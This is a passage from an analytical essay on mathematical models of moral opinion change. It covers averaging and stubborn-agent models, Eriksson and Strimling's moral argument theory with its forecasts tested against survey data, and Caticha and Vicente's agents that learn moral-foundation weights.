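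Martini and colleagues think the procedure works better for values than for facts. They have in mind questions with no correct answer, such as where a group of friends should have dinner. The weights can then represent how much the friends care about one another's wishes, and repeated averaging makes sense because they want to agree. If one of them keeps insisting on a Thai restaurant, the others learn that she feels strongly and may reasonably give way, though she might simply not care what they want.

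Whether this defence extends to moral disagreement depends on whether moral questions have correct answers. If they do, the objections about competence and double counting apply in full. If they don't, the consensus is a settlement among people who care about one another, and it ignores anyone whom nobody in the group cares about. Slaveholders who averaged only with other slaveholders could reach a stable agreement. Measuring the weights people now give one another and running the formula to its end is therefore not enough to estimate what they would think after reflection, because reflection might change some of those weights.

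### Which rules do people follow?

In experiments on influence, people's opinions tend to move toward those of others, but most people barely move. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, asked 89 sociology students in Groningen for their opinions on a range of issues, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then showed each student one anonymous person's opinion and asked again. The shift toward the other person grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as DeGroot's formula requires. By their estimates, a student 60 points away, the distance between Mira and Tom, would move about 13 points, and one 30 points away would move about 5.

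In a second experiment, 100 students exchanged opinions in real time. After first seeing their partner's opinion, 58% kept their own, 35% moved closer and 7% moved away. In some rounds, the researchers tried to make students dislike their partner, for instance by revealing that the partner had betrayed them in a game of trust. The proportions hardly changed, with 33% moving closer and 9% moving away. But the treatment lowered average liking only from 60 to 57 on a 100-point scale, which is still above neutral, so we can learn little from this result about people who loathe each other.

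The weak signs of distancing in *Polarization on Social Media* come from the first of its two experiments. People moved at most about 22% of the way toward an argument, and the estimates suggested they would start to move away from arguments more than about 80% of the scale from their own position. By that estimate, Mira and Tom would still move toward each other. An argument's moral wording had a larger effect than this threshold. Strongly right-wing participants tended to move away from arguments that appealed to harm and fairness, however close the position was to their own, but this effect had largely disappeared a week later. The second experiment used short arguments written by other participants and found no clear influence of any kind.

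There is some evidence of distancing outside the laboratory. Starnini and colleagues describe a Twitter experiment in which conservatives became more extreme after a bot repeatedly showed them posts from the other side. They conclude that such reactions happen, but nobody can yet predict when. Treating repulsion as a general law of influence goes well beyond this evidence.

The evidence on bounded confidence is also mixed. In an experiment by Chacoma and Zanette, most people kept their opinion, some compromised and the fewest adopted the other person's outright. Their response depended on how confident the two people were, and the distance between their opinions made little difference. These results count against a sharp cutoff, and also against the voter model, in which people only copy one another. But in an experiment on wealth redistribution, people converged more with someone they felt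 close to. Convergence may depend on felt closeness, with distance of opinion as only one cause of that closeness.

Another disputed assumption of the voter model is that influence is proportional to numbers. If a fifth of your acquaintances hold a view, you are a fifth as likely to adopt it as you would be if they all held it. Some psychologists think small minorities have more influence than this and others think they have less, and the data have not settled the matter.

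Of the four models, Friedkin and Johnsen's fits these results best, because it combines a pull toward others' views with a reluctance to move. In 2017 Friedkin and Francesco Bullo wrote that it was the only such model supported by a sustained series of experiments on human subjects, a statement that *Countering Election Sway* repeats. Friedkin helped to invent the model, and other teams have tested its rivals less persistently, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison would be. Constant weights are also doubtful, because students in Groningen moved much less after a second exposure than after the first.

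Surveys of whole populations are another reason to prefer a model with stubborn agents. Repeated averaging leads to consensus, but European Social Survey data almost never show it. Starnini and colleagues report that the distribution of opinion on a given question differs less from year to year than between countries or topics, and that it often has five peaks: one in the middle, one at each extreme, and one between the middle and each extreme. People who are partly attached to varied initial views could maintain such a pattern indefinitely.

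The same attachment to first views makes the model a poor account of moral change over decades. Mira and Tom's average view rises from 0.60 to about 0.64 and then stops, because their views always depend partly on their first views, which the formula cannot change. To produce a rise like the one in British acceptance of same-sex relationships, the model would need people with different first views, or something that changes first views.

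## Can the exchange of moral arguments explain which way opinion moves?

Averaging and copying give opinion no preferred direction, but opinion on many moral questions has moved in one direction for decades. In the General Social Survey, American acceptance of homosexual relations rose from 11% in 1972 to 42% in 2012. Over the same period, acceptance of sex before marriage rose from 27% to 56%, and acceptance of a homosexual college teacher from 48% to 83%. Yet the share of Americans who called themselves liberals fell slightly, from 31% in 1974 to 28% in 2012.

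Eriksson and Strimling offered an explanation, later known as moral argument theory, in *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion* (2015). They suggested that arguments for one side of a moral question can persuade almost anybody, while arguments for the other side persuade only some people. If so, ordinary conversation will slowly move a population toward the side with the more widely accepted arguments, even if nobody's underlying values change.

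### What the theory assumes

Suppose Hana judges moral questions only by whether someone gets hurt, while Paul also cares about purity. If Hana opposes same-sex marriage and hears that a ban hurts gay couples, she may change her mind. If she supports same-sex marriage and hears that it is impure, she keeps her view because purity doesn't matter to her. Paul may change his mind in either situation. After many such conversations, most people like Hana support same-sex marriage. People like Paul keep switching sides, but as supporters become more common, they hear the case for same-sex marriage more often than the case against it.

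The theory generalizes this story by assuming that people sometimes hear arguments for views they do not hold, and that an argument occasionally changes someone's mind. It also assumes that nearly everyone gives weight to individualizing arguments, but only some people give weight to binding arguments. In the model, "liberals" are agents who respond only to individualizing arguments, and "conservatives" respond equally to both kinds. These labels match political self-descriptions only roughly.

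People can also defend each view only with certain arguments. The usual case for same-sex marriage appeals to fairness and liberty, and the usual case against it appeals to purity and authority. The view with the better individualizing arguments has the argument advantage. Finally, the arguments and the mix of liberals and conservatives stay fixed, so opinion changes only through people talking to one another.

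### One step of the model

Let q be the share of liberals in the population, l the share of liberals who hold the advantaged view, and c the share of conservatives who hold it. Support in the whole population is then Q = ql + (1 − q)c. In each time step, an agent has a small probability d of hearing an argument for the view of another agent, chosen at random. If the two agents disagree, the listener switches with probability s. The one exception is a liberal who already holds the advantaged view and gives it up with the lower probability (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the argument advantage, between 0 and 1. Strimling and colleagues use these equations for the change in one step:

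l(t+1) − l(t) = ds[(1 − l)Q − (1 − a)l(1 − Q)]

c(t+1) − c(t) = ds[(1 − c)Q − c(1 − Q)] = dsq(l − c)

In both equations, the first term in the brackets represents people adopting the advantaged view, and the second represents people abandoning it. Conservatives copy whoever they happen to meet, like agents in the voter model, so only the liberals give the process a direction.

Suppose half the population is liberal, a is 0.5, ds is 0.1, and both groups are evenly split, so l, c and Q are all 0.5. In the first step, 2.5% of liberals adopt the advantaged view and 1.25% abandon it, so l rises to 0.5125. Among conservatives, 2.5% switch in each direction, so c stays at 0.5. Slightly more than half of liberals now hold the view, so conservatives start to follow in the next step, and c rises to 0.5006. Roughly 84% of liberals and 74% of conservatives hold the view after 50 steps, and about 95%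 and 91% do after 100.

The gap between the groups peaks at about 12 points around the 30th step. *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2024) discusses this pattern as a reason why liberals and conservatives may first grow apart on an issue and then come together, while both keep moving in the liberal direction.

### Why support never falls

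The change in total support follows from the two equations. The change among liberals can also take the form ds[(Q − l) + al(1 − Q)], and the change among conservatives is ds(Q − c). Multiplying the first by q and the second by 1 − q and adding them makes the terms Q − l and Q − c cancel, because Q is the average of l and c. What remains is

Q(t+1) − Q(t) = d·s·q·a·l(1 − Q)

In the worked step, this is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00625, which raises total support from 50% to about 50.6%.

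No factor in this product can be negative, so total support never falls, though support within one group can. If 90% of liberals and 10% of conservatives held the view, the next step would lower liberal support by 1.75 points and raise conservative support by 4. As long as there are some liberals, some supporters and an advantage above zero, total support keeps rising until everybody holds the view. A smaller advantage only makes this take longer. With no advantage, total support doesn't change.

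This result depends heavily on the assumption that conservatives are neutral. In the original 2015 model, each group leans toward its own side. Eriksson and Strimling measured a group's lean as the chance that an argument moves a member away from the group's favoured view, divided by the chance that an argument moves a member toward it, so a ratio of 1 means no lean. If both groups have a ratio of 0.5 and listen to each other as much as to themselves, support for the liberal-favoured view settles at two thirds among liberals and one third among conservatives, wherever it began. A stronger liberal lean, with a ratio of 0.25, raises these figures to about 95% and 71%, but neither group becomes unanimous.

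Everyone can end up on the liberal side even if conservatives aren't exactly neutral. With the liberals' ratio at 0.5, this happens if the conservatives' ratio is at least two thirds. But if the liberals' ratio is 0.9, the conservatives' must be at least 0.91, so when the advantage is small, a slight lean the other way is enough to preserve disagreement. The later model fixes the conservatives' ratio at 1, so the reliability of its prediction of unanimity depends on how accurate that simplification is.

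Eriksson and Strimling also let people in the model hear their own group more often than the other. If there were a conservative media monopoly, or if people were punished for expressing liberal opinions, both groups would hear mainly conservative arguments. Eriksson and Strimling therefore expected the trend mainly in societies with free speech and varied media.

The model also requires many people to switch sides. In the worked step, 25 of every 1,000 people adopt the advantaged view and about 19 abandon it, for a net gain of 6. British acceptance of same-sex relationships rose by about 0.59 in log odds per decade between 1983 and 2022. If q and a were both one half, producing that rise would require about 10% of people to change sides every year while opinion was evenly divided. If two thirds of people were liberals and a were 1, it would still require about 3% a year. Panel surveys suggest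 that lasting changes of mind are much rarer on most moral questions, although gay rights are something of an exception.

### Measuring an argument advantage

To test the theory, researchers quantify each view's advantage by asking people which arguments support which view. In *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022), participants answered a moral question yes or no. They then ticked the arguments on a list that justified their answer and, separately, those they would expect from someone who gave the opposite answer. The arguments were general, such as "someone is denied his or her rights".

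The score uses only four kinds of argument: harm, violence, fairness and liberty. If a participant ticks harm and fairness for "yes" but only liberty for "no", then "yes" scores 0.5, "no" scores 0.25, and the advantage of "yes" is 0.25. The researchers average this advantage over about 100 participants. It can range from −1 to 1, but on 27 questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, it ranged only from −0.24 to 0.28. In the global test, participants instead rated how well each argument applied, and the scores ranged from −0.53 to 0.57, so scores from the two methods are not interchangeable.

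People agree closely on these scores even when they disagree about the issue. Scores from American liberals and conservatives had a correlation of 0.92, and a similar measure of agreement between Americans and Greeks was 0.96. Vartanova et al. (2021) had already found strong agreement among people in the United States, Britain, Brazil and Israel. Participants therefore do more than credit their own side with the best arguments. But they judge only whether an argument applies, so a ticked argument adds the same amount to the score whether it would settle the matter for most people or hardly interest them.

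### From an advantage to a forecast

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, used the scores to forecast answers to 102 questions in the General Social Survey. Their formula is

future log odds = present log odds + (α + β × advantage) × time

Comparing 97 views' advantages with their trends up to 2018 gave estimates of 0.00 for α and 0.24 for β. Because α is zero, the advantage alone determines which way a view should move, while past trends determine how much movement a given advantage produces.

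The formula is close to what the model implies. A small change in Q changes the log odds by about that amount divided by Q(1 − Q), which gives dsqa × (l/Q). Since l and Q stay fairly close, the log odds should rise at a nearly steady rate, in proportion to the advantage and to the share of liberals.

The article doesn't specify whether the 0.24 applies to one year or to the two years between surveys. When the pandemic delayed the 2020 survey to 2021, the researchers increased the predicted changes in log odds by 50%, but this adjustment would be the same in either case. With an advantage of 0.25, a view that starts at 50% would reach about 65% in ten years if the 0.24 applies to one year, and about 57% if it applies to two.

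Past trends fit a one-year unit better than a two-year unit. Acceptance of homosexual relations rose by 0.44 in log odds per decade between 1972 and 2012. That rise corresponds to an advantage of 0.18 if the unit is one year and 0.37 if it is two years, and 0.37 is higher than any advantage Eriksson and colleagues found on the 27 election-survey questions.

### How well do the predictions fit?

In the first large test, in 2019, Strimling, Vartanova, Fredrik Jansson and Eriksson compared argument scores with American trends on 74 moral issues between 1972 and 2016. Nautilus, a science magazine, reported that how fast opinion changed depended largely on how much better the arguments from harm and fairness fitted one side than the other. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* presented the result as a way to predict which opinions will gain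 ground, but the trends in the study had already happened.

Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, later found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and trend across 35 American policy questions. Support for legal abortion whenever the woman wants it, for example, rose from 35% in 1978 to 52% in 2018. Support for removing a book about homosexuality from the library, a position with an argument disadvantage, fell from 40% in 1974 to 14% in 2018.

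The 2022 forecast was a harder test, because the researchers published their method and predictions before the new survey data came out. Of the 102 questions, 60 appeared in the 2021 survey. On those, the forecast's average squared error was 29.7, compared with 32.7 for a forecast of no change, so the typical error was about 5.4 percentage points instead of 5.7. The researchers predicted the direction of change correctly on about 41 of the 60 questions (68%).

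This was a small success by the standard the researchers had set in advance. Simply extending each question's past trend also scored 29.7, although it got the direction right less often, on 60% of questions. Some of the apparent changes in opinion may have come from who answered, because the survey had moved from in-person interviews to a mostly online questionnaire and its response rate had fallen from 60% to 17%.

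Strimling and colleagues attributed part of the error to two events: the protests after the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The forecast did worst on free speech for people who advocate a military takeover, with an error score of 160.8, compared with 128.2 for a forecast of no change. It did well on homosexuality, scoring 3.7 against 14.9. After the researchers removed 14 questions related to the two events, the forecast's overall score was 15.7, compared with 18.3 for extending past trends and 21.3 for predicting no change. They had not planned this analysis, and forecasters do not know beforehand which questions an event will affect.

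They reply that the effects of events fade while arguments keep pushing in the same direction, so the theory should do better over longer periods. When they used data up to 2010 to predict 2018, their method scored 19.9, compared with 27.8 for extending past trends and 44.9 for assuming no change. However, the argument scores they used came from years after 2010, when participants could already have seen much of the change.

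The 2025 global test covered 33 questions in 94 societies, though most societies lacked data on some of them. For the main analysis, Strimling and colleagues excluded countries with severe restrictions on the press and used two sets of surveys. In the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, the correlation between argument advantage and change was 0.87, across 10 questions in 50 societies. In the International Social Survey Programme, it was 0.54, across 15 questions in 14 societies, with a wide margin of uncertainty, from 0.04 to 0.83. Using all the data, they found a correlation of 0.63. Some of the individual results were:

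| View | Argument advantage | Change in log odds per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| A woman may choose to be a single parent | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | −0.25 |
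| Keeping money one has found can be justified | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Parents beating their children can be justified | −0.28 | 0.14 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | −0.38 |

The theory did best where one side had a clear advantage. Opinion moved the predicted way on 13 of the 16 questions with a score of at least 0.3 in either direction, but on only 6 of the other 17. Getting the direction wrong matters less when the predicted change is small, but these errors suggest that other influences easily outweigh a modest advantage. The 33 questions also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because two concern homosexuality and three concern abortion.

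The theory failed most clearly on immigrants' rights. Participants found much better individualizing arguments for equal rights than against them, but the odds of support fell by about a fifth per decade. Strimling and colleagues reply that the theory assumes circumstances stay the same, whereas the number of migrants has grown, and with it concern about economic and social effects. This is plausible, but changing circumstances could also explain some of the theory's successes. Views on divorce, for instance, may have softened because more people had divorced friends and relatives.

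### Could participants be reading the arguments off the change?

Nobody recorded argument scores in 1972. Researchers measured them recently and compared them with decades of earlier change in opinion, so the change in opinion may have shaped the scores. Once most people accept homosexuality, its defenders' appeals to fairness and liberty become familiar from news, films and court rulings, while the arguments against it fade from public debate. Participants today might then find more individualizing arguments for acceptance because it is already the majority view.

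People may also choose their arguments to suit conclusions they have reached for other reasons. Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues found that people often used arguments from harm strategically in debates about women's control of their own bodies, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. If advocates know that harm persuades a wide audience, they will look for a harm that supports their position. An article by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes an experiment on attitudes to marijuana in which researchers wrote an essay opposing legalization on the grounds that it would unfairly harm marginalized groups. A campaign that used such arguments for years could change the advantage that the theory treats as fixed.

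Eriksson, Strimling and their colleagues point out that younger and older participants give almost the same scores, as do people on opposite sides of an issue and people in different countries. This makes it unlikely that the scores merely express approval of the winning side. But all the participants gave their scores after most of the changes had happened, and Greeks and Americans may know the same arguments from the same international debates. The researchers also infer from steady American trends that advantages are stable over time. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this stability directly, and steady trends could have other causes.

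Their best reply is the forecast, since participants could not have based their ratings on answers that Americans had not yet given. Even so, the ratings might reflect past trends, which tend to continue. To rule this out, a forecast from arguments has to beat one from trends. In 2021 it did so only after the researchers removed the 14 questions. Rating the arguments in newspapers and speeches from the 1970s would be a more direct test, if the raters could ignore what they know about later history.

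### Opinion since 2022

The 2022 article also included forecasts for every second year up to 2030. The polling company Gallup asks different questions from those in the General Social Survey, so its polls can show whether opinion moved in the predicted direction but not exactly how accurate the forecasts were. The theory implies that acceptance of homosexuality should have kept rising, because it has one of the largest argument advantages.

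The share of Americans who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in each of the next three years and 62% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Gallup also reported that support for legal same-sex marriage fell from 71% in 2022 and 2023 to 65% in 2026, and that acceptance of changing one's gender fell by eight points in five years, to 38%.

If the formula's unit of time is one year, a view with an advantage of 0.25 that started at 71% in 2022 would have reached about 76% by 2026. Each Gallup figure has a margin of error of five points, and the 2022 result may have been unusually high. But even with a starting point of 64% in 2023, the formula would give 68% by 2026, six points above the actual result. Recovering the full decline from 71% to 62%, about 0.41 in log odds, would take nearly seven years at the predicted rate.

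The decline is also concentrated among Republicans, where the model is least able to explain it. According to Fortune (2026), the views of Democrats and independents on same-sex marriage and relationships have been largely stable, while acceptance among Republicans has continued to fall, and only 35% of them now call such relationships morally acceptable. In the equations, support among conservatives changes by dsq(l − c), so it can fall only if liberals support the view less than conservatives do. Voters changing party could account for some of the fall among Republicans, but not for the national decline, which the equations rule out entirely.

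Americans have also become stricter on other issues. Between 2022 and 2026, acceptance of having a baby outside marriage fell from 70% to 58%, of gambling from 70% to 57%, and of birth control from 92% to 83%, according to Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues*. The conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, in *Belief That Changing One's Gender Is 'Morally Acceptable' Falls to Record Low* (2026), also lists a record low for acceptance of the death penalty. The theory predicts this fall, since support for the death penalty has been declining for decades. But together, these results look more like a general readiness to call things wrong than a movement toward the views with better individualizing arguments.

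Strimling and colleagues could reply, as they did for 2021, that political events have temporarily overcome the effect of arguments. This defence would mean little unless they specified how long an event's effects can last. If acceptance of homosexuality is still well below the forecast in 2030, it will be hard to regard the reversal as temporary.

### Do arguments persuade people in the way the theory requires?

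*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) tested the theory's central assumption directly by giving 375 people moral arguments for a position on nine issues. Individualizing arguments could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while binding arguments worked on conservatives. The moral concerns a person endorsed also predicted which kind of argument would persuade them. Strimling told the Institute for Futures Studies, in *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, that this gives public debate a "built-in moral tilt".

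Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments were less consistent. According to the theory, individualizing arguments, which concern harm and fairness, appeal to everyone. That would be wrong if conservatives regularly moved away from such arguments, as strongly right-wing participants briefly did in *Polarization on Social Media*.

Feinberg and Willer (2015) noted that advocates usually argue from their own moral concerns, and found that they persuade opponents better by appealing to the opponents' concerns. This supports the idea that an argument has to fit its audience. It also suggests that a liberal position could gain conservative support through binding arguments, which the theory leaves out when it calculates an advantage.

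Strimling and colleagues answer that the theory can hold even if some arguments fail and some opinions don't rest on arguments. They accept that many moral judgements come from intuition, but see no reason why intuition should push a whole population in a particular direction. If arguments occasionally change minds, even a slight imbalance between the two sides' arguments can add up over decades. However, intuitions can also shift in one direction, for example when people get to know gay colleagues and stop feeling disgust. These people might change their view first and adopt the fairness argument afterwards.

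If conversation drives the change, the views of people who talk about politics more should have shifted further. Eriksson and colleagues tested this in two American surveys, with 4,395 and 17,653 respondents. Liberals who discussed politics more often were more likely to hold liberal moral views, especially where the argument advantage was large. Among conservatives, the frequency of discussion made little difference. The theory predicts both results, although the prediction for conservatives depends on how often the modeller assumes they talk to liberals. The data are observational, so it is also possible that committed liberals seek out political conversation.

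### Other explanations

Generational turnover is the simplest rival explanation. Eriksson and Strimling argued in 2015 that American support for same-sex marriage had risen too fast for turnover alone to explain. They are probably right, but in Clery's British figures turnover accounts for most of the change on cohabitation, which also has a large argument advantage. Eriksson and colleagues later extended their account to cover such cases. If young people begin with their elders' current views and then discuss moral questions more often than older people do, each generation will end up further along than the last. This would reconcile the theory with the stability of adult opinion, but it would conflict with the model's equations, which assume that all agents keep arguing at the same rate forever. Tests that use only national totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

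According to world society theory, a global elite spreads norms from the top down. Governments adopt these norms to gain acceptance abroad, and their populations may follow. This could explain why opinion has moved similarly in so many countries. When Strimling and colleagues repeatedly divided the societies they studied into two random halves, the correlation between the changes in the two halves ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. Strimling and colleagues reply that world society theorists have not predicted how opinion will move on specific issues, and Eriksson and colleagues object that top-down accounts do not explain where the elite got its views. Both points are fair, but a lack of detailed predictions does not make a rival theory false. Elite influence and persuasive arguments could also work together.

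Modernization theory is the most serious alternative explanation. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that as societies become richer and safer, people worry less about security and care more about individual rights and self-expression. Acceptance of divorce, homosexuality and women's independence should then rise together, as it has. Shifts in opinion would also correlate highly with argument advantage almost automatically, because the advantaged view is usually the one liberals favour. Across the 35 American policies, a policy's argument advantage correlated at 0.80 with its popularity among liberals relative to conservatives.

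Strimling and colleagues point out that modernization theorists have not explained why opinion changes faster on some issues than on others. Their own theory explains this with some success, and it also predicts faster change in societies that rely more on individualizing concerns. They found such a difference, but the estimate was only just distinguishable from zero. Modernization theory would also predict this difference, since people who grow up in stable and secure conditions tend to rely more on individualizing concerns. Strimling and colleagues treat the theories as partly compatible, because prosperity may have created the liberals whose conversations then changed everyone else's opinions.

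The theories differ most clearly over whether the moral concerns themselves have changed. Moral argument theory assumes that the mix of liberals and conservatives stays fixed, and the steady share of Americans who call themselves liberal seems to support this. But the meaning of the labels may have shifted, so that someone who called himself conservative in 2012 might have had concerns that would have counted as liberal in 1972.

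Haslam, McGrath and Wheeler (2019) tracked moral language in Google's collection of digitized books from 1900 to 2007. They found that respect for authority had declined since the beginning of the twentieth century, that care and compassion had become more prominent since the 1980s, and that moral judgment based on loyalty to country and family had risen steadily. Books reflect the people who write and publish them better than they reflect the public, but these trends still suggest that the mix of moral concerns changes over time. The growth of loyalty, a binding concern, also fits poorly with a simple shift toward individualizing concerns.

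## What if people learn from one another which moral concerns matter?

Moral argument theory starts with a fixed mix of liberals and conservatives and doesn't explain how people came to care about harm, loyalty or purity. Nestor Caticha and Renato Vicente of the University of São Paulo have worked with colleagues on models in which people also learn these concerns from one another. When two agents disagree about an issue, they adjust how much weight they give to different moral concerns, so one conversation can change their opinions on many other issues.

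### How one conversation changes an agent's weights

In *Agent-Based Social Psychology*, Caticha and Vicente (2010) give each agent five weights for how much it cares about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each issue has five numbers for how well or badly it scores on those concerns. The agent's opinion is the sum of its weights, each multiplied by the issue's matching number. A positive total means "acceptable", a negative one means "unacceptable", and the size shows how strongly the agent feels. The squares of an agent's weights always add up to 1, because Caticha and Vicente did not want to imply that some agents are more moral than others.

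After hearing a neighbour's opinion, an agent updates its weights by the rule

new weights = old weights + ε × F × issue

and then rescales them. The step size ε sets the speed of learning. If the two agents disagree, F is the neighbour's opinion. If they agree, F is the neighbour's opinion multiplied by δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much agreement counts relative to disagreement.

This example uses two foundations, harm and purity. Hana from the previous section cares only about harm, so her weights are (1, 0). Paul's are (0.6, 0.8). They discuss an act that prevents some harm but offends purity, so its numbers are (0.6, −0.8). Hana's opinion is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × (−0.8) = 0.6, and Paul's is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.28.

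Suppose Paul hears Hana's opinion and ε is 0.5. They disagree, so F is 0.6, and his weights become (0.6 + 0.18, 0.8 − 0.24) = (0.78, 0.56), or (0.81, 0.58) after rescaling. His opinion is now 0.02, so he barely accepts the act. If he hears Hana's 0.6 again, they agree, and his response depends on δ. His opinion stays at 0.02 if δ is 0, rises to 0.08 if δ is 0.2, and rises to 0.31 if δ is 1.

If Hana had heard Paul's original opinion instead, her weights would have changed to (0.99, 0.12). She would then mildly oppose an act that offends purity but harms nobody, where before she had no opinion. Under DeGroot's averaging rule, her opinion would have changed only on the act they discussed. Agents who agree can also make each other more extreme. If two agents both hold an opinion of 0.6 and δ is above zero, each moves the other above 0.6, which cannot happen under averaging.

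### When a shared outlook forms

To study whole populations, Caticha and Vicente simplify the model. Their agents exchange opinions about a single average of all the issues under discussion, called the Zeitgeist. The two researchers also add chance and a second parameter, α, which represents peer pressure.

Each pair of neighbours has a disagreement penalty equal to the product of their two opinions with the sign reversed. For Hana and Paul it is 0.168. When neighbours agree, the penalty is negative, which makes it a reward, and it is multiplied by δ. Two agents who both hold 0.6 get a reward of 0.36 if δ is 1 but only 0.072 if δ is 0.2. At each step an agent tries a small random change in its weights. It keeps any change that lowers its total penalty, and keeps one that raises the total by Δ with probability e^(−αΔ). For an increase of 0.1, that probability is about 90% when α is 1 and 45%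 when α is 8. When peer pressure (α) is strong, agents therefore seldom move away from their neighbours' opinions.

When α and δ are both low, random changes undo agreement as fast as it forms. Neighbours still influence each other, but opinions across the whole society average out to zero, and one person's moral weights don't help predict a stranger's. When α or δ is high enough, a common outlook survives, and most agents lean toward the Zeitgeist. Physicists call this change a phase transition. Here it is gradual, because the shared outlook grows from nothing as the population crosses the border between the two regimes. In the simulations, α is proportional to 1/δ at the border, so a population with half the δ needs twice the peer pressure to maintain a shared outlook. Agents with a low δ gain little from agreeing, so agreement does little to stop them from changing their moral weights.

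The Zeitgeist sets the axis along which opinion can form, but not which side agents take, because the cost is the same whether everyone favours the average issue or opposes it. Caticha and Vicente start every simulation with the agents already in favour.

### Matching agents to questionnaires

Caticha and Vicente compared their agents with 14,250 Americans who had completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. The respondents also placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers calculated the overlap between each person's weights and a reference direction. If the reference gives all five foundations equal weight, someone who does the same scores 1, and someone who relies only on harm and fairness, in equal measure, scores 0.63.

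| Self-description | Respondents | Average overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 2,919 | 0.825 | 0.084 |
| Liberal | 5,604 | 0.877 | 0.069 |
| Slightly liberal | 2,009 | 0.907 | 0.063 |
| Moderate | 1,448 | 0.932 | 0.056 |
| Slightly conservative | 879 | 0.964 | 0.035 |
| Conservative | 1,087 | 0.979 | 0.026 |
| Very conservative | 300 | 0.976 | 0.040 |

Caticha and Vicente then simulated societies of 400 agents, all with the same δ, and looked for the δ that best reproduced each political group. With peer pressure held constant, agents that learned mainly from disagreement resembled liberals, while agents that also learned from agreement resembled conservatives. They call this difference a cognitive style. All the groups, including the very liberal, fell on the side of the border where agents keep a common outlook.

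In *Moral foundations in an interacting neural networks society*, Vicente, Susemihl and colleagues (2013) matched the full distributions. They also ran the model on Princeton's Facebook network, in which 6,596 people have an average of 89 connections each. The fits were similar once the researchers lowered the peer pressure per neighbour to keep the total the same.

### How much the match proves

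The ranking of the groups was close to guaranteed. A higher δ pulls agents toward the Zeitgeist, so any group with a higher average overlap will get a higher δ. The researchers also had no independent measure of the Zeitgeist, and used the average weights of the conservative and very conservative respondents as the reference direction. People tend to be close to their own group's average, so this choice favours a high overlap among conservatives. The choice has some justification, since conservatives weight the five foundations fairly evenly.

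The spread within each group is a better test, because the researchers did not need it to rank the groups. In both the model and the data, it shrinks from liberals to conservatives. But it has to shrink somewhat, because nobody can score above 1 and conservatives are already close to it. A more exact check uses a simplified formula that Vicente and colleagues derive, in which the number of agents with overlap h is proportional to (1 − h²)e^(ch), where c is the product of δ, total peer pressure and the group's average overlap. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 times the distance between the group's average and 1, which is much too high for the very liberal (0.12, compared with an actual 0.084) and much too low for conservatives (0.015, compared with 0.026). Careless answers could explain the extra variety among conservatives, but not why the very liberal are more alike than the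 formula implies. Simulations on a network need not follow the formula exactly.

In the formula, the distribution depends only on the product of cognitive style (δ) and peer pressure, so doubling either has the same effect. The questionnaire results therefore cannot distinguish between the two. Conservatives may learn more from agreement than liberals do, or they may live among people who punish dissent more.

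The five foundations are also interchangeable in the model. Someone who cares only about authority and purity has the same overlap, 0.63, as someone who cares only about harm and fairness, and the model would produce both types equally often. But real liberals overwhelmingly rely on harm and fairness. Vicente and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't explain this, and suggest human evolution as the reason.

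### Where a cognitive style might come from

The idea that liberals and conservatives learn differently came partly from a 2007 brain study. Participants got used to responding to a frequent signal and had to hold back when a rare one appeared. Liberals showed a stronger electrical response linked to errors, with a correlation of 0.59 between ideology and the response. Kremláček, Musil and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Liberalism and Conservatism in a Post-communist Country*, repeated the experiment with 100 young Czechs and found no relationship. Petropoulos Petalas, Schumacher and Scholte (2024), in *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?*, studied 928 Dutch people and found no consistent link between ideology and the size of the anterior cingulate cortex, the region that produces this response. The size of a region doesn't measure its activity, and "liberal"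 may mean something different in Prague than in New York. Still, the assumption that liberals and conservatives learn differently has much weaker support now than when Caticha and Vicente adopted it.

In *For whom will the Bayesian agents vote?*, Caticha, Cesar and Vicente (2015) also propose a social origin for the difference between how liberals and conservatives learn. Each agent has a formative period in which it learns as efficiently as probability theory allows. At first it has no firm expectations, so it learns about equally from agreement and disagreement. With experience it begins to predict other agents' opinions, and it learns mostly when a prediction fails. Its learning style then stops changing, as if at the end of adolescence. Agents that had many exchanges while young end up resembling liberals, and those that had few resemble conservatives.

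Caticha and colleagues cite a study in which people with more friends in adolescence were more likely to become liberals. But that study found the link only among people with two copies of a particular gene variant, and the model does not explain this restriction.

### Several issues at once

Reducing public debate to one average issue makes the mathematics manageable, but it leaves out the number of issues, which mattered in the group's first model. In *Opinion Dynamics of Learning Agents* (Vicente, Martins and Caticha, 2008), agents learned from separate issues, one at a time. When they discussed only a few issues, they split into factions with extreme and opposite views. When they discussed many, factions failed to form and moderate disagreement persisted, because learning from one issue kept disturbing what an agent had learned from another.

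Komarova (2026), in *When minor issues matter*, reaches a similar result with different rules. In this model, people are drawn to those who share their views on the most important issues. Opinions become more polarized and less diverse when a few issues carry most of the importance than when importance is spread widely.

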